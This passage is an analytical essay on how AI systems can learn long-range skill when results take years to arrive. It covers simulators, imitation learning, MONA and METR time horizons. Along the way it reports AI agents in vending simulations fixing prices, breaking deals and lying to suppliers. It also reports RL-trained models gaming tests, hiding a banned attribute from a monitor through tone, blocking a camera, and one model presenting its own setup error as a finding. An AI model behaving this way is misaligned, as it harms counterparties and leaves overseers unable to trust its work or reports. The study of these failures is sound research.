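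Forecasting is also an unusually good use of records because a forecast doesn't change the event. Once we know that a company failed, we can score every possible forecast, including those nobody made. Forecasting also doesn't require separating causes from warning signs. If companies that replace their chief executive usually fail, a forecaster should expect failure after a replacement. But an adviser that learned to oppose replacements for that reason would do harm. Christiano's idea of training a predictor has the same problem when a developer uses the predictor to choose among plans that no company has followed.

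### Simulators with known and unknown rules

Simulators don't have the problem of missing actions, because a computer can try any plan. Silver and Sutton list many successes in simulation, including poker, StarCraft II, a racing game, manipulating a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres. They also note that these agents didn't move on from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

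A Go simulator has no modelling error, because the rules define the game completely. Robots are harder to simulate, since no one knows exactly how slippery a floor is or how worn a joint will be. But the laws of motion are well known, and a developer can vary the uncertain quantities at random. A robot that learns to walk on thousands of simulated floors, from ice to rubber, will probably manage the real one, and the developer can check this in a few hours with the real robot.

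No one has equations like these for a market, a school or a government. People respond to a new policy and to what they expect others to do about it. The developer can vary interest rates and customers' tastes at random, but this covers only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. If the simulator leaves out competitors who copy a successful product, changing its other settings won't make up for that. Testing the simulator's five-year predictions on new companies also takes five years.

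### How simulator errors grow and how training finds them

Suppose a company grows by 2% a month and a simulator predicts 2.5%. After one month the simulated company is half a percent too big, which nobody would notice in ordinary sales figures. After 60 months, the real company is 3.3 times its original size and the simulated one is 4.4 times, so the simulated company is about a third too big.

Errors in single events also add up. If a simulator has a 1% chance each month of producing something that couldn't really have happened, such as a bank renewing a loan that any real bank would refuse, the chance of at least one such event in five years is:

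1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

After that, the simulated company has reached its position in a way no real company did. The simulator's later predictions are also less reliable, because its builders had no data about such companies.

Training makes these errors worse by selecting for them. Say that the true quality of strategies varies with a standard deviation of one percentage point of success, and the simulator's errors vary independently with a standard deviation of three points. If both follow a bell curve, the part of a strategy's apparent advantage that is real is, on average:

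1² / (1² + 3²) = 10%

The best of 1,000 strategies would then look about 10 points better than average but actually be one point better. If the simulator's errors were as small as the real differences, the best strategy would look 4.6 points better and actually be 2.3 points better. Simulation is therefore worthwhile even with sizeable errors, but the developer should expect much smaller gains than the simulator shows. These figures also assume bell curves, which is optimistic. If a simulator has one large flaw, such as a bank that never refuses a loan, a thorough search will find strategies that depend entirely on that flaw.

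### Simulated businesses

Some simulators are now quite close to the start-up example, though so far people mostly use them as tests. The best known is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an AI agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to run a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers by searching the web, orders stock by email and sets prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which can cover more than 200 simulated days, and takes five to ten hours of real time.

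Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In one short run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. It then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

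The program simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a normal price, a normal level of sales and a figure for how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the weather, the day of the week, the season and the variety on offer. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can stay organised, but an agent trained on thousands of runs would also learn GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o had underestimated how much umbrella buyers care about price, the trained agent might fill the machine with umbrellas priced too high for real buyers.

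The second version lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the average final cash balance across five runs. Andon Labs, the AI safety company that created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Futurism reported averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro.

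Andon Labs also ran a competition in which several agents had machines at the same location and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 won against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents bought drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). In earlier runs, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 called a price-fixing plan "technically collusion" and went ahead with it, while GPT-5.5 never accepted such an offer.

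Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and suppliers stop dealing with customers who lie to them. Real cartels sometimes make money, but a simulation that leaves out prosecutors and lasting reputations makes price-fixing and lying more profitable than they would be for a real business. An agent can exploit this modelling error. A developer could add fines to the simulator, but would have to think of every such consequence in advance.

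It is less clear how much honesty reduces earnings in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. It also scored lower on a spatial reasoning test, so better conduct may not explain the whole drop in earnings.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer simulators. Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each cover one online store, RetailBench covers a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench covers up to four stores with a shared warehouse. *AutoVend* itself examines how agents perform as a vending business grows to more sites. A formula can roughly describe customer demand in all of these businesses. It would be much harder to write one for a product that doesn't exist yet, which is what many start-ups are trying to sell. Real trials are a useful check, but they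 take as long as running the business does. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes one from 2025, in which Claude ran a real shop in an office for about a month.

### Simulated people

A language model could play each customer, employee and investor, which might capture reactions that a formula misses. Backlund and Petersson simulated the vending machine's suppliers this way. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, the program looks up facts about the company online, and GPT-4o uses them to write the wholesaler's reply, which arrives the next day.

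But these suppliers only have to answer questions and take orders, while the start-up adviser needs to know whether customers will still be paying in year four. By then, those customers will have talked to one another, changed jobs and seen rival products. Training would also favor whatever persuades the language model, which may not persuade the people it represents.

The developer could test simulated people against old records, for example by simulating the market of 2018 and comparing the result with what happened. But the language model's training data covers 2018 and the years after it, so a simulated customer from that year might avoid a product because the data included its later failure. Telling the model to act as if it were 2018 probably wouldn't prevent this, since *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that models followed such an instruction poorly. The simulator could therefore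 do well on the past and still predict the next five years badly.

### Training across many simulated worlds

Christiano also gave a reply that doesn't require an accurate simulator. A developer could train a system in many different simulated environments, each with its own rules and rewards. To do well, the system would have to work out how each new environment behaves and what it rewards, then act to get that reward. The system might then treat the real world as one more unfamiliar environment. Simulated tasks can also require a lot of thinking without taking years of calendar time.

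Ngo doubted that this skill would carry over, because doing something over a much longer period usually means doing something different. An AI can increase someone's knowledge over ten minutes by telling them things, but doing so over a year might require original research. Similarly, cutting reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with cutting it over ten years. Ngo also thought it unrealistic that an AI would try to get high rewards on tasks that last months or years, and more likely that it would carry over some general version of its training goals, such as following instructions.

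Christiano agreed that getting richer over 100 minutes is very different from getting richer over a year, but said the 100-minute version is almost useless outside fields like day trading. Developers will therefore want training tasks long enough to involve preparing for the future and acquiring flexible influence. Christiano argued that such tasks are similar enough to even longer ones for the skill to carry over.

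Ngo said that prediction might be an exception, because it is a natural concept that transfers easily from simulation to reality. The forecasting results give this some support. Chandak and colleagues checked whether their model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another, and found that training on much nearer events improved one measure of consistency by 44% and another by 19%. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, but earlier research found that these measures correlate with accuracy.

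In simulations, a system that acts could plausibly learn habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as keeping money in reserve or trying an idea cheaply before committing to it. But even a system that learns new environments very well needs feedback from each new one. A start-up adviser trained this way could learn within weeks how its first real company's customers respond to a price. If the founders had split their shares equally and fell out in year four, the adviser would have no evidence from that company about the effects of the split until then. It would have to rely on its simulations' assumptions about how founders quarrel.

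## Imitating experts and judging plans in advance

An AI adviser trained in simulation depends on its simulator to show accurately how founders quarrel, but many investors and lawyers have watched real founders do it. A developer can use what these people know without waiting for a new result. One way is imitation, which trains the AI to do what experienced people did in similar situations. The other is process-based training, which rewards the AI when an experienced person approves of its plan.

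### How an imitator's mistakes grow

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the developer collects records of the situations founders faced and what they did in each, trains a network to predict their choices, and then uses its predictions as decisions. Training uses no reward, so the developer doesn't have to wait five years for the result.

The trouble starts when the network acts on its own predictions. Suppose it mistakenly agrees to supply a large customer at a loss. Good founders rarely get into that position, so their records contain little about how to get out of it, and the network's next choice is more likely to be wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage, which two of them had proved earlier:

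extra cost ≤ T² × ε

T is the number of steps, ε is the chance of a mistake in the situations the expert would meet, and each step adds a loss between 0 and 1. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With 300 decisions and a mistake rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 90, so nearly a third of the decisions could go wrong. For some tasks, the damage does grow with the square of the number of steps.

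Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, in which the network acts and the expert then says what to do in each situation the network reached. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the network and repeats. If the expert can recover from any single mistake while losing at most u steps, the main part of the bound falls to u × T × ε, where ε now counts mistakes in the situations the network itself reaches. With u = 5, this part of the bound is 1.5 decisions instead of 90.

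DAgger worked well on a driving game, where the car can leave the track and an expert can correct it within seconds. A founder could also immediately say what to do about a loss-making contract, but the adviser would first have to get a real company into that position. DAgger therefore brings back much of the delay that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### When more steps do no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the square isn't inevitable, even without an expert on call. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models. Instead of counting wrong choices, training penalises the network by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what the expert did. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's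 by at most:

8 × R × log(2M/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, n is the number of recorded episodes, M is the number of policies that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear in the guarantee because the proof limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, and an episode in which it does can lose at most R.

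The number of steps drops out completely only if the total reward doesn't grow with it, the network uses the same weights at every step (otherwise M grows), and the expert's policy is among the M candidates. If a reward arrives at every step, or each step has its own weights, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If both are true, it can again grow with the square of that number.

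Start-ups fit the first condition well, since a success counts as 1 no matter how many decisions led to it. With 10,000 recorded companies, a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, the adviser's success rate would be at most 1.4 percentage points below the founders', whether a company makes 300 decisions or 3,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the real guarantee would be weaker, but extra decisions still wouldn't weaken it. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse on long episodes than on short ones.

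Human founders are harder to copy. They may choose differently on different days, and the shortfall then generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of companies, so halving it takes four times as many. They may also react to something the records leave out, such as a nervous tone in a customer's voice, in which case no candidate policy matches theirs.

If founders succeed one time in ten, even an adviser that copies them perfectly will succeed only one time in ten. The developer could copy only the founders who succeeded, but many of them were lucky. Suppose half of all founders follow a strategy that works 15% of the time and half follow one that works 5% of the time. Three quarters of the successes come from the better strategy, so an adviser that copied successful founders would succeed 12.5% of the time instead of 10%. This is a useful gain, but it requires knowing how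 the old companies turned out.

### Where the experts' skill came from

Few founders have run more than a handful of companies, yet some make good decisions whose results take years to appear. Much of what they know came from other people. In the interview with Sutton, Patel used the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt takes many steps, from making the bait and finding the seal to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could work them all out by reasoning. Over a very long time, cultures found methods that worked. Young people learn them by copying their elders, perhaps with small changes.

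If this is right, the slow trial and error has already happened, and the imitator doesn't have to repeat it. In business, for example, start-up contracts commonly make founders earn their shares over several years, so that someone who leaves early forfeits most of them. A founder who copies that clause has some protection against a falling-out without having seen one, because earlier founders and investors learned from their own. Investors also stop funding methods that keep failing, and lawyers and accountants pass on the ones that last. An AI trained on contracts, case studies and founders' memoirs can learn much of this.

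Sutton accepted the seal-hunting story but called cultural learning "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He argued that infants have no examples to follow when they wave their hands and move their eyes, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He also argued that people become useful in a job by learning its details, such as what their clients like, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

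Patel's point seems stronger when results arrive late. An infant sees immediately what its hand did, so trial and error works well, but a person can complete only a few five-year trials in a working life. Sutton's point about particulars still applies to the adviser, which would need to learn about each company's customers.

A culture's lessons can also go out of date. Seals probably behave much as they did centuries ago, but a rule about where to advertise online may be outdated in two years. Imitation also doesn't solve credit assignment, because an apprentice who doesn't know why the method works will copy a useless ritual as faithfully as the step that keeps the meat safe.

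### Checking a plan in pieces

Imitation offers little guidance on a plan that no founder has tried, but a supervisor may still be able to judge it if its parts are familiar. Ought gave the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Nobody had operated a telescope like it, but engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

In its case for process-based training, Ought argued that developers could split each long task into short tasks that make sense on their own, have people demonstrate or grade those, and combine the results. Splitting a task is itself a short task, so the system could learn to do that too. This approach is called factored cognition.

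Suppose someone wants to know whether to take iron supplements. The system would clarify the question and search for studies. It would then check whether each study was a randomised trial with a low risk of bias and participants who resembled the person asking. It would discard the studies that failed and combine the rest. A person can grade any of these steps without waiting to see what the supplements do.

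The supervisor of Ought's business adviser could split up a decision in the same way. If the adviser proposed that a start-up hire ten salespeople, separate checks could cover how long the company's cash would last, how many customers each current salesperson brings in, and roughly how long new recruits take to become useful. An investor could review all three in an afternoon.

Ought claimed that this approach works where results are unavailable and leaves no outcome measure to game. Ought feared that very capable systems trained on outcomes would eventually find it easier to compromise sensors or corrupt institutions than to do what people wanted. If an adviser's reward doesn't depend on the year-five accounts, training gives it no reason to falsify them.

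Both advantages have limits. The third check depends on someone having seen how recruits did at other companies, so the method still uses old results, though they can come from many places. Plans can also fail because of combinations of parts that look fine separately, such as a low price and an expensive sales team. And the adviser can still game the supervisor by making a bad plan persuasive enough to be approved.

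### Rewarding each step with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested how much cheating disappears when a system can't earn credit for what happens later. MONA is a Google DeepMind method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The two kinds of training score an action differently:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

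MONA: reward now + approval now

Approval is a supervisor's estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much an action improves the system's prospects. The system can therefore learn to prepare for the distant future, but only in ways that make sense to the supervisor.

Suppose the start-up adviser decides in its first month how the company will measure its progress. With ordinary training, choosing a lenient measure earns the adviser rewards later, when the measure leads to flattering reports. With MONA, the adviser earns a reward for the choice only if the investor thinks the measure is good.

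The first experiment had the same structure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA used the same grades and got a lower measured score, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

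In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that cash flow indicated the right answer 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

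The model had learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary was favourable when she was Welsh and stressed how little money she had left when she was English. With MONA, the model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its performance. The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because ordinary training produced the same hints when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

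The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents trained to plan far ahead used one of the two boxes to block the camera and then pushed both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed to plan further ahead to do well, but even with a lot of error, they could find a planning length at which it did well without cheating.

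In another test, which matters more for late results, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the grader's opinion with an outcome. They let a fixed model finish the loan decision and used its score as the approval, and the hints about nationality came back. A developer who approved the adviser's decisions according to how they turned out in a five-year simulation would therefore lose much of MONA's protection. The supervisor may work hard to predict the outcome, for example by commissioning research or opening a prediction market. But traders who noticed a hidden trick might predict success because of it, and approval based on their predictions would then reward the trick.

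These experiments were small, and the language-model tasks had only two steps each. MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a plan that flatters the investor who will grade it.

### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

Silver and Sutton object to advance judgement in general. They argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human judgement in advance limits an AI's performance, because people can't reward a strategy unless they recognise that it is good.

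The best-known example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was better because it learned from experience without human knowledge. He added that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it. Ought also concedes that in vision and language, systems trained as a whole on results replaced systems built from separate, understandable parts.

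This is a strong objection where results are quick, as they are in Go. It is weaker for the start-up adviser, because getting above the ceiling requires the five-year results that the developer doesn't have. The theorem that an AI can learn nearly as much from a total reward as from rewards for every step doesn't help, since the total arrives in year five. The ceiling may also be well above what the supervisor could do alone. It is usually easier to evaluate a plan than to make one, so an investor may recognise a good strategy without being able to invent it. When nobody can tell why a strategy should work, it may be another 37th move, or it may be a way to score well without succeeding, which is impossible in Go because the score depends only on winning.

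### How well people and models judge research plans

AI safety research is a useful test of advance judgement, since much of it concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. The AI has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

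The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, while other researchers' scores agreed an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from pairs chosen for their clear differences. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, with judgements at all confidence levels included. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident judgements made after discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong calculated that researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Fable 5's results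 give this some support, since it scored only 48% when it did little reasoning, but most of the other models didn't improve consistently with more reasoning.

A system in training could easily exploit some of the models' errors. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on that.

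For the start-up developer, the difference between 60% and 77% could matter a lot. Suppose the plans' true chances of success vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the adviser drafts ten plans and uses the one the judge scores highest. If plan quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves, a judge that picks the better of two random plans 60% of the time raises the success rate by about half a point. A judge with 77% accuracy raises it by about 1.2 points, and a perfect judge by 1.5. A real judge would probably do worse, because random plans would usually be harder to tell apart than the pairs in *TASTE*.

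*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows which of its proposals would have succeeded. If the experts share a mistake, a model has to make the same mistake to get full marks. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a standard that didn't depend on raters. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This test is also imperfect, because a proposal that nobody else pursued may still be good.

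Models do much better when they can try their ideas. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models directed research on eight AI problems by choosing experiments for a separate coding agent to run and report on. Each attempt was limited to 120 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts, and its choices were worth 2.3 times as much experimental computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks differ from *TASTE*'s in other ways, but quick results probably explain part of the contrast, since a model that picks a poor experiment can find out and choose another. The start-up adviser could correct its prices in the same way, but when it proposes an equal split of the shares, it may have only the investor's opinion to learn from until year four.

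## How much long-range skill short training still gives

A developer may finish training the start-up adviser on investors' opinions, early sales and old records without seeing how any company it advised did after five years. That alone doesn't make the adviser bad at five-year strategy, since people seem to learn at least some of this skill in other ways.

### The moon landing

Carlsmith's essay argued that very late rewards are hard to train on. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that people went to the moon without training on moon landings. They had the same kind of brain as people thousands of years earlier, and they pursued a goal that took years to reach.

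Byrnes also gave an example similar to the start-up adviser. Someone gives an AI an account containing $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. After the withdrawal, they wait another year before pressing the button while lawyers and accountants check whether the AI broke the law. Byrnes assumes that the AI wants the reward and can't yet steal the button. If it can also plan, he sees no reason why its training would need to include earlier billion-dollar companies. An argument that the AI must fail would also imply that no person could decide to make a billion dollars and then do it.

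This is a good answer to the claim that long-range skill can come only from training on long-range results. It is less useful for predicting what a particular AI can do, because the example assumes an AI that can already make and carry out long-term plans. The comparison with people also gives skill a little too much credit. Some people have turned a small sum into a billion dollars, but a great many have tried, and it is hard to say how much skill contributed to the successes.

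The moon landing was a project with a very long horizon, but many of its parts gave quick feedback. Engineers could fire an engine on a test stand and see within minutes whether it worked, and astronauts flew around the moon before anyone tried to land on it. The laws of motion also stayed the same throughout.

Byrnes thinks that in most work, unlike in tasks such as designing a bridge, failure becomes visible before it is catastrophic. A company that hires a poor head of marketing, for example, will eventually notice that it has no new customers. That seems right for marketing, but noticing may take a year, and a training program can't use many lessons that each take that long.

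### Counting in factors of ten

In the exchange with Ngo, Christiano gave a more quantitative reason to expect the skill to carry over. He argued that if training can handle everything from one second to one month, two years isn't much further. A month is about 2.6 million seconds, so training has already covered more than six factors of ten. Two years is 24 months, which adds about 1.4 more. Going from a month to five years adds about 1.8. If training episodes stop at a week, as Shah thinks they may, going to five years adds about 2.4.

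On this view, someone who expects the skill to stop carrying over has to explain what is special about the last step. Ngo's example of reported crime suggests an answer. A police chief might reduce reported crime over the next ten minutes by parking a patrol car on the busiest street. Over ten years, the result depends much more on recruitment, schools and whether people trust the police enough to report crimes. Ngo was mainly discussing whether an AI's goals would carry over, but the point applies to skills too.

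Of the two examples, the jump from ten minutes to ten years is nearly six factors of ten, while the one Christiano asked about is little more than one. Even a single factor of ten can change the task. During a company's first month, no annual contract comes up for renewal and the founders have hardly had time to fall out. Both may have happened by the end of the second year, but an adviser with practice on many first months would have seen neither.

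A model trained on short tasks may still have read about events that took years. Barak asked Christiano whether training that depends on quick scores almost contradicts long-term goals. Christiano agreed that this is a "headwind" for complex skills that people can judge only over long periods, but he pointed out that language models learn a lot about long periods from very short tasks. For example, a model reading a company's history might have to predict the next words after "Four years later, the founders". The prediction can be scored immediately, even though the events took four years. To do well over many such passages, a model has to learn something about how companies and partnerships end.

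Christiano also thought that most planning consists of short pieces of thinking about long-range questions. Listing ways an equal split of shares could go wrong takes a few minutes, and so does rewriting the founders' agreement to deal with them. A developer can train both skills on questions that have quick answers. Christiano was less sure about forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply, which may need longer practice.

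Barak expected AI systems that work for long periods to consist of parts that make visible progress in the short term. A self-driving car could cross the United States by driving from one point to the next, without training on thousands of coast-to-coast trips that reward it only for reaching Los Angeles. This works well because finishing one stretch of road leaves the car ready for the next. But a start-up can finish its first year in a way that ruins the second, for example by buying sales with discounts it can't afford. To divide a five-year goal into useful shorter goals, someone has to know which first-year results are worth having.

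Some of that knowledge may come only from following companies for years. Perhaps founders who will later fall out behave in some recognisable way in the first six months, but nobody has written it down. An adviser that had watched hundreds of partnerships reach year four could learn to recognise this behaviour, but one trained on text and short tasks could not. The scarcity of late results matters most here, because a better-designed training signal cannot replace observations that nobody has made.

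It is hard to know how many skills can be learned only from large numbers of late results. People also struggle to learn from five-year results, as Christiano noted when listing reasons to doubt that long tasks will be a special weakness of AI. An investor follows a few dozen companies to their final outcomes in a career. An AI could therefore lack the skills that take thousands of late results to learn and still be no worse than the investor, who lacks them too.

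### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not the number of steps, the feedback delay, or how long the model works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

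METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model would finish a task ten times as long as its horizon about one time in eleven. Success rates also vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

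Models have been getting too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) noted that the newest models already failed relatively few of the tasks in its enlarged set, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of those tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

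If that rate continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 10,000, or five years of full-time work, in about eight doublings, which would take until spring 2029. But sixty people could in principle do 10,000 hours of programming in about a month, and a computer could test the finished program the same day. Adding people doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a company will survive until year five.

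The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92. Faisal adds that most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

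METR's data also bears on whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty, as Christiano's argument suggests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. These results don't suggest that models reach a limit at longer tasks, but a developer can't assume that going from a month to two years will be one of the easy increases.

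METR's evaluation doesn't include long delays, which is its main limitation as evidence about late results. A full evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which METR says should take about a day if nothing breaks. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. It also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

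### Work that needs judgement

The November update included a few tasks that computers can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

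Other measurements show a gap between checkable tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal describes calculations by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the real-world horizon at nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give about five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI.

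Epoch AI ran a similar test using its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to one another. In the October round, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person who handed in work of that quality would have had to revise it.

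GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This would worry anyone who planned to let such a model run a company. A start-up adviser that made the same kind of mistake might send invoices to the wrong addresses, conclude that customers won't pay, and spend the next six months on a cheaper product.

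Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

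These are serious weaknesses for long projects, which depend on going back to an early idea and noticing what has turned out to matter. But feedback in Epoch's test takes only as long as reading the work. METR's staff could likewise score a proposed evaluation without waiting to see whether it ever caught a dangerous model. These tasks were hard mostly because success is difficult to define. A developer could collect thousands of such judgements in a year and train on them, which isn't possible with results that take five years to arrive.

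The weaknesses may therefore shrink without any progress on late feedback. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. The remaining failures do not prove that long-range skill requires long-range training.

### Forecasts over several months

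Forecasting contests have longer delays. The site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. In the spring 2026 round, a typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The summer questions ran from May to August, so the wait for a result was at most about four months.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals in points per question. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

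| Round | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck, because equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Choosing the bots well also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

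Even so, this is the best evidence here that skill at slow questions can come mostly from quick training. The professionals had practised on questions that take months to resolve, and the bots caught up with them in about a year. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports similar evidence from a contest between AI models and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

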